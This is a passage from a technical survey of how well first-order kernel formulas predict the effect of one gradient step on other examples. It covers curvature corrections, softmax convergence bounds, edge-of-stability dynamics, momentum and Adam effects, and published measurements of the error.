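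Substituting $g_c=J_c^\top r_c$ turns the contribution of the loss curvature into $(K_{ac}r_c)^\top B_a (K_{ac}r_c)$. Computing this term requires only the kernel block, the residual of $c$ and the predictions on $a$. The term is never negative for squared loss or cross-entropy, because both are convex in the outputs, so omitting it biases the formula toward overestimating falls in loss and underestimating rises. The contribution of the model curvature can have either sign, and is zero if the network is linear in its parameters or already fits $a$ perfectly.

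### A step-size sweep in a linear model

In the linear example from the beginning, the only curvature comes from the loss. The input is (1, 0) for $c$ and (3, 1) for $a$, and both targets are 1. A step on $c$ moves the first parameter from 0 to $\eta$, so the output becomes $\eta$ on $c$ and $3\eta$ on $a$. The loss on $c$ changes by $-\eta+\tfrac12\eta^2$, and the loss on $a$ changes by $-3\eta+4.5\eta^2$.

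| Learning rate | Predicted change on $a$ | True change on $a$ | True change on $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.03 | −0.02955 | −0.00995 |
| 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.255 | −0.095 |
| 1/3 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.278 |
| 2/3 | −2 | 0 | −0.444 |
| 1 | −3 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −6 | +12 | 0 |

A step on $c$ with a learning rate of 1/3 moves the output on $a$ exactly to its target. Larger steps overshoot, and above 2/3 they raise the loss on $a$. The step lowers the loss on $c$ at any learning rate below 2, so between 2/3 and 2 it lowers the loss on $c$ but raises the loss on $a$, even though the pairwise kernel term is positive.

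For any linear model with one output and half-squared loss, if the formula predicts that a step on $c$ will lower the loss on $a$, the step will instead raise it once $\eta$ exceeds $2r_a/(K_{ac}r_c)$. This limit shrinks as the model fits $a$ more closely. If the residual of $a$ were −0.1 instead of −1, the limit would drop from 2/3 to 1/15. A step on a poorly fitted example can therefore push the prediction for a well-fitted one past its target at a learning rate that is harmless for other examples.

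Loss curvature is also easier to correct for. We can add the predicted output shift $-\eta K_{ac}r_c$ to the model's outputs on $a$ and compute the loss there, instead of multiplying the shift by the residual of $a$. In a linear model, this gives the exact loss after the step at every learning rate.

### When the outputs themselves bend

The model $f(x)=u\,v\,x$ with both parameters at 1 shows the effect of model curvature. Train it on $x=1$ with target 0. The residual is 1 and the gradient is (1, 1), so the step moves both parameters to $1-\eta$. The kernel predicts that the output on any other input $x$ changes by $-2\eta x$. The true output is $(1-\eta)^2x$, a change of

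$$(-2\eta+\eta^2)\,x .$$

At a learning rate of 0.1, the kernel predicts an output change of $-0.2x$, and the true change is $-0.19x$. At a learning rate of 2, the kernel predicts a change of $-4x$, but both parameters change to −1 and no output changes.

Model curvature can lower or raise the loss on the observed example, depending on that example's residual. Let $a$ have input 2, so its output is 2 before the step. If its target is 0, the loss on $a$ changes by $-8\eta+12\eta^2$ up to second order, where loss curvature adds $8\eta^2$ and model curvature adds $4\eta^2$. If its target is 4, the change is $8\eta+4\eta^2$, where loss curvature still adds $8\eta^2$ but model curvature subtracts $4\eta^2$.

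Litman and Guo bound this kind of error in the predicted outputs. If the Jacobian of the observed example changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance the parameters move, the error in the output shift is at most $\tfrac12\beta$ times the squared length of the step. In the example, $\beta=|x|$ and the squared length is $2\eta^2$, so the bound is $\eta^2|x|$, which equals the true error. The bound covers only the outputs, and a bound on the loss would also need the curvature of the loss.

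Including both curvatures still leaves out third-order and higher terms. *Predicting Block-Coordinate Performance via Cross-Curvature* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence on their size by comparing two ways to update a network's blocks of parameters, all at once or one after another. From the same starting point, both schemes lower the loss equally to first order, so any difference after one step comes from second-order and higher terms. Over 500 training iterations, the second-order terms correctly predicted which scheme would give the lower loss in 98.0% of iterations for an ordinary neural network, 83.4% for federated learning and 97.6% for LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model through small added matrices. The test concerns blocks of parameters rather than pairs of examples, and the percentages measure only how often the predicted difference had the correct sign.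 They still suggest that second-order terms are informative at the learning rates in those runs.

### Why weakly related pairs have the largest relative error

Dividing the second-order term by the first-order term gives the relative error of the formula, as a fraction of the predicted change:

$$\frac{\eta\,\bigl|g_c^\top H_a\, g_c\bigr|}{2\,\bigl|g_a^\top g_c\bigr|}.$$

In the linear example, this ratio is $0.1\times9/(2\times3)=15\%$ at a learning rate of 0.1. Keeping the error to at most 5% requires a learning rate of 1/30 or less. If the second-order and first-order terms have opposite signs and the ratio is above 1, the first-order formula gives the wrong sign for the change in loss.

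The numerator contains the gradient of $c$ twice but doesn't contain the gradient of $a$. When the two gradients are nearly perpendicular, the denominator is close to zero, but the numerator need not be. Suppose, for the untrained digit classifier again, that every kernel block is $k$ times the identity, the outputs move linearly, and the learning rate makes $\eta k$ equal to 1. A step on an image of a 4 then raises the output for "4" by 0.9 on every other image and lowers each of the other nine outputs by 0.1.

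| Observed image | Predicted change in loss | True change | Error relative to prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another 4 | −0.900 | −0.841 | 7% |
| A 9 | +0.100 | +0.159 | 59% |

The absolute error is 0.059 in both rows, which is a small fraction of the strong effect but more than half of the weak one. The formula is therefore more reliable for identifying the examples a step affects most than for determining the sign of a weak effect.

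Averaging over many weak pairs does not remove this error, because loss curvature contributes an error of the same sign for every pair. If all ten digits are equally common, the first-order kernel terms between random images average to zero, as the previous section calculated, but the average loss on other images still rises by 0.059.

A small kernel block is less of a problem for the first-order formula than a small pairwise term. The first-order term is linear in the block and the contribution of the loss curvature is quadratic, so halving the block halves the relative error from that source. The contribution of the model curvature does not scale with the block in this way, so a step on $c$ can change the outputs on $a$ at second order even when it leaves them unchanged to first order.

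### The leave-one-out gap is more accurate than the losses

The leave-one-out loss on a batch and the ordinary training loss after the full step both have second-order errors that do not shrink as the batch grows, but the difference between the two losses has a much smaller second-order error.

Leaving out $a$ adds the small push described in the previous section to $w^{+}$, the parameters after the full batch step:

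$$w^{+}_{-a}=w^{+}+\frac{\eta}{b-1}M(g_a-\bar g).$$

The two points are only a distance of order $\eta/b$ apart. Both losses on $a$ include whatever the long shared step to $w^{+}$ does, at every order, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. What remains is the slope of $\ell_a$ at $w^{+}$ times the short displacement. The slope at $w^{+}$ differs from the slope at $w$ by an amount of order $\eta$, and multiplying that by $\eta/b$ gives the error:

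$$\frac1b\sum_a\ell_a(w^{+}_{-a})-\frac1b\sum_a\ell_a(w^{+})=\frac{\eta}{b-1}\operatorname{tr}(M\Sigma_B)+O\!\left(\frac{\eta^2}{b}\right).$$

This holds if the gradients and Hessians stay bounded as the batch grows. Litman and Guo start their proof from the same displacement but state the error only as $O(\eta^2)$. That weaker bound would be nearly useless for large batches, because the gap is of order $\eta/b$ and an error of order $\eta^2$ could be much larger.

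The batch of three gradients from the previous section shows the difference. Copying each gradient 100 times leaves the mean and the covariance unchanged but raises the batch size to 300. At a learning rate of 0.1, the linear model gives these values:

| | Batch of 3 | Batch of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order term in the training loss | 0.0078 | 0.0078 |
| Predicted gap | 0.078 | 0.00052 |
| Error in the predicted gap | 0.0061 | 0.00007 |

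In the large batch, the second-order term in the training loss is 15 times the gap, but the error in the gap is about 14% of the gap. In the batch of three, the error is 8% of the gap. The gap and its error shrink at the same rate as the batch grows, so the relative error does not improve. The learning rate must still be small, but it doesn't have to be smaller for larger batches.

### The softmax convergence radius

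A different limit on step size applies to networks trained with cross-entropy. In *Ghosts of Softmax*, Sao (2026) asks how long a step can be before the Taylor series of the loss stops converging. Beyond that length, adding more terms no longer improves the approximation.

Cross-entropy contains the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, one for each class. The inputs to the exponentials are the network's outputs, called logits. Suppose each logit moves linearly along the step, from $z_k$ to $z_k+s_k\tau$, where $\tau$ is the distance moved and $s_k$ is the slope of logit $k$. The loss then contains

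$$\log\sum_k e^{z_k+s_k\tau}.$$

For real distances $\tau$, the sum is positive and its logarithm is smooth. But if $\tau$ is complex, the sum can be zero, and the logarithm has a singularity there. A Taylor series converges only up to the distance of the nearest singularity, even if the singularity is not on the real line. For example, $\log(1+e^x)$ is smooth for every real $x$, but $1+e^x$ is zero at $x=i\pi$, so the logarithm's Taylor series around zero converges only for $|x|<\pi$.

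Sao derives the exact radius for two classes and a lower bound for any number of classes:

$$\rho=\frac{\sqrt{\delta^2+\pi^2}}{\Delta}\quad\text{(two classes)},\qquad \rho\ge\frac{\pi}{\Delta}\quad\text{(any number)}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the two logits before the step, and $\Delta$ is the logit-derivative spread, the largest slope minus the smallest. The proof of the bound treats each exponential as an arrow in the complex plane. The imaginary part of $\tau$ rotates arrow $k$ in proportion to $s_k$. If the arrows' angles span less than half a turn, the arrows all point to the same side of some line and cannot sum to zero.

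The step on $c$ changes the logits on $a$ by about $-\eta K_{ac}r_c$. By the bound, the series is certain to converge if the largest entry of this vector exceeds the smallest by less than $\pi$. This means that the step changes the odds between any two classes by a factor of less than $e^\pi$, or about 23.

The first-order formula keeps only one term of the series, so it can be inaccurate even when the series converges. In the digit example, the spread of the logit changes is $\eta k$, so $\eta k=3$ is inside the bound for convergence. The predicted rise in loss on a 9 is then 0.3, but the true rise is 1.07. Adding enough further terms would recover the true value.

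Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality in probability, gives a more direct accuracy guarantee. If the logits move linearly and their changes have spread $D$, the loss-curvature error of the first-order formula lies between 0 and $D^2/8$. This bound holds both inside and outside Sao's radius. At $D=\pi$ it allows an error of up to 1.23, more than half the initial loss of a ten-class classifier. It guarantees an error below 0.01 only when $D$ is below about 0.28, less than a tenth of the radius.

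### Experiments on the softmax bound

Sao tested the bound by dividing the length of each step by $\pi/\Delta$, taking $\Delta$ as the largest spread over the examples considered. The step reaches the bound at a ratio of 1. In the most controlled test, Sao gave each of six small, converged networks a single gradient step, with ratios from 0.01 to 100. None failed below 1, the linear model began to fail at about 1, and the others began to fail between 1 and 10. Steps along 20 random directions gave a similar transition near 1, though steps along the gradient did damage at lower ratios.

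In another test, Sao divided the logits by a temperature between 0.25 and 64, which multiplies the predicted radius by the same number. The step lengths at which networks collapsed had a standard deviation of 0.992 across temperatures. Dividing them by the predicted radius reduced this to 0.164. This supports the idea that changes in the logits limit the step length. It is weaker evidence for the role of complex singularities, because any limit on changes in the temperature-scaled logits would depend on temperature in the same way, including one based on $D^2/8$.

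Sao also trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for ten epochs with momentum. Some runs used a fixed learning rate, while in others a controller set it at each step to hold the ratio at a chosen value.

| Learning rate | Largest ratio | Median test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 0.005 | 1.11 | 80.4% |
| Fixed, 0.01 | 1.23 | 82.6% |
| Fixed, 0.1 | 5.87 | 78.5% |
| Fixed, 0.5 | 29.34 | 57.5% |
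| Controller, ratio 0.5 | 0.50 | 80.4% |
| Controller, ratio 1 | 1.00 | 85.3% |
| Controller, ratio 2 | 2.00 | 84.4% |
| Controller, ratio 4 | 4.00 | 72.1% |

The best results came from ratios of 1 and 2. At a ratio of 1, a step changes the difference between two logits by about $\pi$ on the most strongly affected image, far too much for the first-order formula to be reliable there. The change is smaller on most images, and the formula may still work for them. The runs were short, and Sao estimated the radius from at most 256 images of the current batch, so the exact optimum could differ in longer training.

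The radius also shrinks as a network becomes more confident, because the slopes of its logits grow. With a fixed learning rate, the formula can therefore become less accurate late in training. Early on, kinks in the network may limit the step more than the softmax does. In a two-layer transformer that classified digits, Sao compared the softmax bound with the estimated distance to the nearest kink in the hidden units. The kink was closer than the softmax bound at 94 of 100 measurements in the first third of training, but the softmax bound was tighter at 97 of 105 in the last third.

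### How gradient noise lowers the limit

In the cases so far, the gradient is known, but in training it varies with the examples drawn for each batch. Amir (2026), in *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization*, extends Litman and Guo's theory and derives a step-size condition that includes this noise.

Let $e$ be the vector of prediction errors on the test distribution, and let $A$ be the matrix that converts residuals on the training examples into movements of the test predictions. For a plain gradient step, $A$ consists of the kernel blocks between test and training examples. If the training residuals have mean $\bar r$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the expected change in half the squared test error is

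$$-\eta D+\frac{\eta^2}{2}V,\qquad D=e^\top A\bar r,\qquad V=\|A\bar r\|^2+\operatorname{tr}(A^\top A\,\Sigma).$$

$D$ is the first-order improvement per unit of learning rate, and $V$ measures how far the step moves the test predictions. If $D$ is positive, the expected test error falls exactly when

$$0<\eta<\frac{2D}{V}.$$

The best learning rate is $D/V$, half the limit. If $D$ is zero or negative, no positive learning rate lowers the expected error.

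For the pair in the linear example, $D=3$ and $V=9$, so the limit is 2/3 and the best learning rate is 1/3, as in the sweep. If the target of $c$ is noisy, so that its residual still averages −1 but has a standard deviation of 3, $D$ remains 3 but $V$ rises to $9\times(1+9)=90$, and the limit drops to 1/15. The pairwise kernel term has the same average in both cases, so that average doesn't show the drop. A larger batch shrinks the noise part of $V$, as McCandlish and colleagues derived, and so allows larger steps.

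The condition is exact for squared error when the outputs change linearly with the parameters. It accounts for the curvature of the loss but not of the model, and Amir notes that applying it to a real network requires controlling the linearization error separately. It also covers only one update. Noise can never lower the expected error within that update, but it changes the starting point for later updates, and the theorem does not rule out a benefit there.

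### Training at the edge of stability

A small enough learning rate would in principle make the second-order term negligible, but training with a fixed learning rate tends to increase the curvature until that term is as large as the first-order one.

The relevant quantity in full-batch training is the sharpness $S$, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the training loss, which is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. On a one-dimensional quadratic loss $\tfrac12Sx^2$, a gradient step multiplies $x$ by $1-\eta S$. If $S$ is greater than $2/\eta$, each step moves $x$ across the minimum to a point farther away on the other side.

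*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes a Vision Transformer, an image classifier, trained on part of CIFAR-10 with squared loss and a learning rate of $\eta=0.01$. The sharpness rose until it reached $2/\eta=200$ after about 2,900 steps. The parameters then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction and the loss went up, as the quadratic model predicts. But training didn't diverge as it would in that model. The sharpness dropped below 200, the oscillations died down, and the cycle started again. For the rest of training, the sharpness stayed near 200, and the loss fluctuated over short periods but fell over long ones. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

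The drop in sharpness comes from a third-order term. When the parameters are displaced by $x$ along the sharpest direction, the gradient gains a component $\tfrac12x^2\nabla S$. Gradient descent steps against this component, which lowers the sharpness $S$, and larger oscillations lower it more. Adding only the second-order term to the kernel formula would not be enough in this regime, because that term alone predicts divergence.

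At the edge of stability, the error in the first-order formula varies by direction. Along a direction with curvature $h$, the second-order term cancels a fraction $\eta h/2$ of the predicted fall in training loss. This fraction is 100% in the sharpest direction, but only 5% in a direction whose curvature is a twentieth of the sharpness. The formula therefore overstates the total improvement more when more of the gradient lies in the sharp directions.

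Cohen and colleagues also derive a smooth path, the central flow, that follows the parameters with their oscillations averaged out. When only one direction is unstable, this path follows the gradient after removing the component that would change the sharpness. The matrix $\Pi$ that removes this component acts like a preconditioner, and the loss on $a$ changes along the path at a rate set by the terms $r_a^\top J_a\Pi J_c^\top r_c$. A kernel formula can thus describe the averaged movement even where it fails for individual steps, though the oscillations also contribute to the actual loss on $a$.

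### What happens with small batches

For training on batches, the full-batch sharpness is no longer the right measure. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, use batch sharpness, the curvature of a batch's own loss along its own gradient, averaged over batches:

$$\mathbb{E}_B\!\left[\frac{g_B^\top H_B\, g_B}{\|g_B\|^2}\right].$$

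Earlier work found that batch sharpness settles near $2/\eta$ in plain stochastic gradient descent. A step on a batch lowers the loss on that batch by $\eta\|g_B\|^2$ to first order, and the second-order term adds back $\tfrac12\eta^2g_B^\top H_Bg_B$. At a batch sharpness of $2/\eta$ the two are equal on average, so the first-order formula's error for a batch's effect on itself is about 100% of the decrease it predicts.

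*SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that, with a learning rate of 0.01, batch sharpness clustered around 200 for batches of 100, 500 and 2,000 examples. At batch size 100 it reached about 183, which makes the second-order term about 92% of the first-order one.

These measurements describe how a batch affects its own examples. The loss on other examples may curve less along the step, but the first-order effect on them is usually much weaker too, as the gradient noise measurements of McCandlish and colleagues showed. Batch sharpness alone therefore does not determine the relative error for a pair of distinct examples, which has to be measured directly on single steps. Andreyev and colleagues also trained small image classifiers with squared loss and a constant learning rate. The values could differ with cross-entropy or a decaying learning rate.

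Second-order terms can matter even when they are small at each step. In *Learning the identity*, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a network with two weights, one per layer. Its best solutions are the pairs of weights whose product is 1, which form a curve. The expected loss is the same everywhere on this curve, so to first order the average step does not move the weights along it. Stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 still drifted along the curve until both weights were 1 or both were −1, the points on the curve where the expected squared length of the gradient is smallest.

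A finite step differs from continuous gradient descent by $\tfrac12\eta^2Hg$. To second order in $\eta$, training on a batch behaves like continuous descent on the batch loss plus $\tfrac{\eta}{4}\|g_B\|^2$. This added term contains the same quantities as the first-order formula, because $\|g_B\|^2$ is the average of the self-terms and pairwise kernel terms in the batch. Cohen and colleagues tested a correction of this kind in full-batch training and found that it improved predictions slightly while training was stable but failed at the edge of stability.

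### Momentum mixes in earlier examples

Most practical optimizers do not step along the current gradient alone. Momentum keeps a running sum $v$ of earlier gradients, multiplies it by a number $\beta$ below 1 at each step, and adds the new gradient:

$$w^{+}=w-\eta\,(\beta v+g_c).$$

With the common setting $\beta=0.9$, the current gradient accounts for only about a tenth of the total weight in a long run. The loss on $a$ may rise after a step on $c$ because of an example from several steps ago. The pairwise kernel term still describes the contribution of $c$, but that contribution is the difference between two steps from the same state, one with $g_c$ and one without it. Up to second order, the difference in the loss on $a$ is

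$$-\eta\,g_a^\top g_c+\eta^2\beta\,v^\top H_a\,g_c+\frac{\eta^2}{2}g_c^\top H_a\,g_c .$$

The middle term is new, and it can be large. If recent gradients all resemble $g_c$, then $\beta v$ is about nine times as long as $g_c$, and the middle term is 18 times the last one. A learning rate small enough for a single plain step may then be too large for the same gradient with momentum. The gradient of $c$ also stays in the running sum, so it continues to affect $a$ in later steps, with a weight that falls by 10% each time.

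Leave-one-out estimates are less sensitive to this problem because the running sum is fixed before the batch is drawn. Every leave-one-out step in the batch therefore contains the same momentum, which cancels from the gap.

Andreyev and colleagues trained small networks on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images to measure how momentum changes the curvature at which training settles. Batch sharpness settled near $2(1-\beta)/\eta$ for batches of up to about 16 images and near $2(1+\beta)/\eta$ for large batches. With momentum $\beta=0.9$, these levels are $0.2/\eta$ and $3.8/\eta$.

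For small batches, the second-order term of the current gradient is therefore only about 10% of its first-order term, a tenth of the ratio for plain gradient descent. But momentum also applies this gradient in later steps, which brings its total weight to $1/(1-\beta)=10$. If we treat its full contribution as a single step with learning rate $\eta/(1-\beta)$, the second-order term is again as large as the first-order term. For large batches, the second-order term of the current gradient alone is almost twice the first-order term.

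Andreyev and colleagues tested whether these levels mark a real stability limit by restarting training from saved points with slightly different settings. In small-batch training, a higher learning rate, a smaller batch or more momentum each caused a temporary spike in the loss, and the curvature then settled at the new level.

### Adam's preconditioner depends on the gradient

Adam combines momentum with a preconditioner, which divides each parameter's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. With a preconditioner $M$, the second-order term becomes $\tfrac12\eta^2g_c^\top MH_aMg_c$, which depends on the curvature along the rescaled step. Rescaled steps still have a stability limit. Cohen and colleagues find that RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, also oscillates at the edge of stability, and that these oscillations move it towards regions of lower curvature,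 where it can take larger steps.

Adam's $M$ depends most strongly on the current gradient at the first step, when the running average contains only the current squared gradient. That step therefore moves every parameter with a nonzero gradient by almost exactly $\eta$, whatever the gradient's size. Doubling the residual of $c$ doubles a plain gradient step's effect on $a$ but doesn't change the effect of Adam's first step.

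The linear example shows how this breaks the symmetry between examples. The gradients are (−1, 0) for $c$ and (−3, −1) for $a$. Under plain gradient descent, a step on either example lowers the loss on the other by $3\eta$ to first order. If Adam's first step is on $c$, it raises the first parameter by $\eta$ and leaves the second unchanged, which lowers the loss on $a$ by $3\eta$. If its first step is on $a$ instead, it raises both parameters by $\eta$, which lowers the loss on $c$ by only $\eta$.

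Later in training, a typical gradient has little influence on $M$, because with the common setting of 0.999 for the running average, the current squared gradient has a weight of 0.001. But if one gradient entry is 100 times its typical size, it multiplies the running average by about 11 and so shortens the step for that parameter by a factor of about 3.3. A kernel block that uses the preconditioner from the previous step would overstate the effect of such an example by the same factor.

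The optimizer that Litman and Guo propose also has this dependence. Their theory fixes $M$ before the batch is drawn, but their algorithm updates Adam's running averages with the current gradient before using them to set how far each parameter moves.

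## Experiments that take one step and measure the change

To test the first-order formula, an experimenter saves the network's parameters, computes the pairwise kernel term for two examples, takes one gradient step on one of them, and measures the loss on the other again. The remainder is the difference between the measured and predicted change in that loss. Most published tests depart from this procedure. Some measure groups of examples instead of pairs, some calculate a bound on the error instead of measuring it, and some compare one approximation with another.

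### Computing the prediction

For $N$ examples and $p$ outputs, the full kernel has $N^2p^2$ entries, so the memory it needs grows with the square of the number of outputs. In *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2022) estimate that the kernel for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and only ten classes, takes more than 1.8 terabytes.

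Language models have far more outputs. Llama-2, for example, scores each of 32,000 possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), so the kernel block for two predicted tokens has about a billion entries. In the version with 7 billion parameters, the Jacobian for one predicted token has more than 200 trillion entries.

The pairwise kernel term can be computed without either of these matrices. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, gives $g_a=J_a^\top r_a$ without storing $J_a$. One backward pass for each example and one dot product then give $g_a^\top g_c$ exactly. This number shows how the loss changes but not which outputs change. It also depends on the targets, so changing a label requires computing a new gradient.

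An intermediate option is to compute $J_a g_c$, which, multiplied by $-\eta$, gives the predicted changes in all $p$ outputs on $a$. Forward-mode differentiation does this with roughly as much compute as a few ordinary evaluations of the network, and the result is enough to calculate the previous section's correction for loss curvature.

Comparing many examples requires storing many gradients, each with one number per parameter. Random projection shortens them by multiplying each gradient by the same random matrix, which approximately preserves their dot products. *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (Engel, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reduces each gradient to 10,240 numbers. *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (Jiao and Xiong, 2026) uses 8,192 and reports a correlation of at least 0.9999 between the projected and exact dot products.

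Estimates for weakly related pairs can be inaccurate even when the overall correlation is high. With 8,192 random directions, the typical error in a dot product is about 1% of the product of the two gradients' lengths. If the cosine of the angle between two gradients is 0.01, the typical error is about as large as the dot product.

### Replacing each block with one number

Some uses need a measure of similarity that doesn't depend on the labels. Researchers then often replace the block $K_{ac}$ with a single number times the identity matrix. There are two common choices:

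$$k_{\text{sum}}=\frac1p\sum_{i,j}[K_{ac}]_{ij},\qquad k_{\text{trace}}=\frac1p\sum_i[K_{ac}]_{ii}.$$

The sum-of-logits kernel, $k_{\text{sum}}$, treats the sum of the network's outputs, divided by $\sqrt p$, as the network's only output. Mohamadi and colleagues call it the pseudo-NTK. The trace kernel, $k_{\text{trace}}$, averages the diagonal of the block. Engel and colleagues use a version that divides by the lengths of the two Jacobians instead of by $p$, so every example has a similarity of 1 with itself. That version cannot predict the size of a change because it discards the scale of the derivatives.

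| Quantity | Numbers stored for all pairs | Backward passes per example | Dot products per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full blocks | $N^2p^2$ | $p$ | $p^2$ |
| Trace kernel | $N^2$ | $p$ | $p$ |
| Sum-of-logits kernel | $N^2$ | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient dot product | $N^2$ | 1 | 1 |

For CIFAR-10, the sum-of-logits kernel needs about 18 gigabytes instead of 1.8 terabytes, but it loses information about how raising one output affects the others. A two-class classifier shows how much this can matter. Suppose both diagonal entries of a block are 2 and both examples have the residual $(-0.5, 0.5)$. The table gives the pairwise kernel term for three values of the off-diagonal entries.

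| Off-diagonal entries | Exact term | Trace kernel | Sum-of-logits kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The trace kernel leaves out the off-diagonal entries. The sum-of-logits kernel includes them, but it measures only the wrong kind of change, in which every output rises by the same amount. Such a change leaves the predicted probabilities the same, and it drops out of the exact term because the residual entries under cross-entropy always sum to zero.

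The approximation is better justified in a wide network before training, because the last layer's weights are then independent random numbers and the off-diagonal entries mostly cancel. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that for fully connected ReLU networks at initialization, the relative error of the sum-of-logits kernel shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the width.

Their proof doesn't cover trained networks. They also trained four types of image classifier on CIFAR-10 with stochastic gradient descent and found that the entries and largest eigenvalues of the approximate and full kernels moved apart during training. Yet within 50 epochs, kernel regression with the two kernels gave almost identical predictions of new images' labels.

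This agreement doesn't show that the approximation predicts one-step changes well. Kernel regression fits its coefficients to the training data, so doubling every entry of the kernel leaves the regression's predictions unchanged, but it would double every predicted effect of a gradient step. Engel and colleagues fitted a simple classifier on top of each kernel and checked how closely its confidence tracked the original network's. The classifier on the trace kernel tracked it most consistently, but here too the fitting compensates for errors in the kernel's scale.

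### Early measurements between pairs

Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019), in *Stiffness*, measured the sign of the dot product between two examples' gradients and the cosine of the angle between them. Both tended to be higher for examples of the same class. On CIFAR-100, whose 100 image classes fall into 20 broader groups, they were also higher for examples of different classes in the same group. He and Su (2020), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, took actual gradient steps on one example and compared how much the predictions changed on that example and on another. The neural networks' predictions changed little on inputs dissimilar to the first example, an effect that He and Su did not find in linear classifiers.

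Stiffness is a normalized version of the first-order prediction, and local elasticity is a measured change. Results from both support the idea that similar examples affect each other more, but neither measures the error of the first-order prediction.

### How large the error is

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) gives the most direct error figures. At each training step, its method, In-Run Data Shapley, estimates how much each training example contributes to lowering the loss on a validation example. It adds up these estimates over the run, so it doesn't need to retrain the network. The paper reports that the first-order estimate of the one-step change in validation loss generally has a relative error below 10%. Adding the second-order term reduces this to below 4%.

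These figures suggest that the first-order formula can be useful at practical step sizes, but with limited room to increase the step size. If the error is 10% at one learning rate, at ten times that rate the omitted second-order term is about as large as the predicted change. The figures describe typical changes and may not hold for weakly related examples.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, give a much lower figure of less than 1%, but they calculated it instead of measuring it. They study machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model while preserving its performance on the rest. For a plain gradient step on the observed example itself, the ratio of the remainder to the first-order term is at most

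$$\frac12\,\eta\,\lambda_{\max},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ bounds the curvature of the example's loss along the step. Citing earlier measurements, they assume that this curvature is typically below 200. With a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, the ratio is then at most 0.01.

This bound becomes weaker when the updated and observed examples differ. If their gradients have equal length and the cosine of the angle between them is $s$, the bound becomes $\eta\lambda_{\max}/(2|s|)$. With the same numbers, the bound rises to 10% at a cosine of 0.1 and 100% at a cosine of 0.01. The curvature can also differ from the value assumed here. The Vision Transformer that Cohen and colleagues trained had a curvature near 200 because its learning rate was 0.01, and training at a smaller rate can lead to higher curvature. The loss on an individual example can also be much more curved than the average loss over a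 dataset.

Experiments in the same paper support the formula in some settings and may contradict it in others. The proposed algorithm, HAMU, chooses each update so that the first-order formula predicts a rise of at least a set amount $Q$ in the loss on the examples to forget. Chen, Niu and colleagues tested it on ResNet-20, a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with a learning rate of $10^{-4}$. When they set a separate target for each layer, the measured rise in loss was almost exactly proportional to $Q$ ($R^2 = 0.999$). This supports the predicted scaling, but proportionality alone doesn't show that the predicted size was right.

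When they instead set one target for the whole network, the loss fell for small values of $Q$, even though every update should have raised it. Curvature could explain this. The algorithm clips gradients to a maximum length of 1, so an update has length at most $\eta$. If the curvature is 200, the second-order term can reach $100\eta^2$, which is 2% of the predicted change when $Q=0.5\eta$ but 100% when $Q=0.01\eta$. Sampling could also be a cause, because the algorithm computes its gradients on small batches, while the plotted loss covers all the examples to forget.

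A similar problem appeared with Llama-2-7b, where a variant of HAMU was supposed to lower the loss on the retained examples with each update, but the loss rose slightly. Chen, Niu and colleagues attribute this to a poor linear approximation, and a smaller learning rate fixed it. This fits their explanation, though a smaller learning rate also reduces the effect of noise in the batch gradients.

### Testing a second-order correction

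Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked at individual tokens instead of groups. Their method, POLCA, splits the change in each token's loss into contributions from movement along selected directions in parameter space. For a direction $b$ and a parameter change $\Delta w$, the contribution to the loss on $a$ is

$$(b^\top g_a)(b^\top\Delta w)+\tfrac12(b^\top H_a b)(b^\top\Delta w)^2 .$$

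The first part is the first-order prediction restricted to one direction, and the second corrects for curvature. The researchers chose the directions in which the training loss curved most, so they expected the correction to matter.

The main test used a transformer with about 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. It trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. The correction was small. The first- and second-order estimates had an average cosine similarity of 0.99987, assuming the two column headings in the paper's table were swapped by mistake. As printed, the table gives 0.0005, which contradicts the paper's statement that the estimates are very similar.

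The correction also made little difference to POLCA's results. Kangaslahti and colleagues used the method to find groups of tokens that the model learned at the same time. With the correction, 97.3% of the tokens in the best group for "carrying" required carrying a 1, compared with 94.8% without it.

Agreement between two approximations doesn't show that either matches the true change in loss, because both could omit the same higher-order terms. The comparison also covers at most 50 directions out of more than 9 million, and each estimate spans several training steps. The paper gives the interval as 20 steps in one place and 5 in another.

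The correction was approximate, because computing $b^\top H_a b$ separately for every token would have taken too much compute. In a check on 400 tokens, its root-mean-square error was 0.145. We can't tell whether this error is large without knowing the typical size of the exact values.

### Learning rates are not comparable across optimizers

Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024) varied both the learning rate and the optimizer in *Deep Learning Through a Telescoping Lens*. Their telescoping model approximates a network's output after $T$ steps by adding up the first-order changes:

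$$f_a(w_T)\approx f_a(w_0)+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}J_a(w_t)\,(w_{t+1}-w_t).$$

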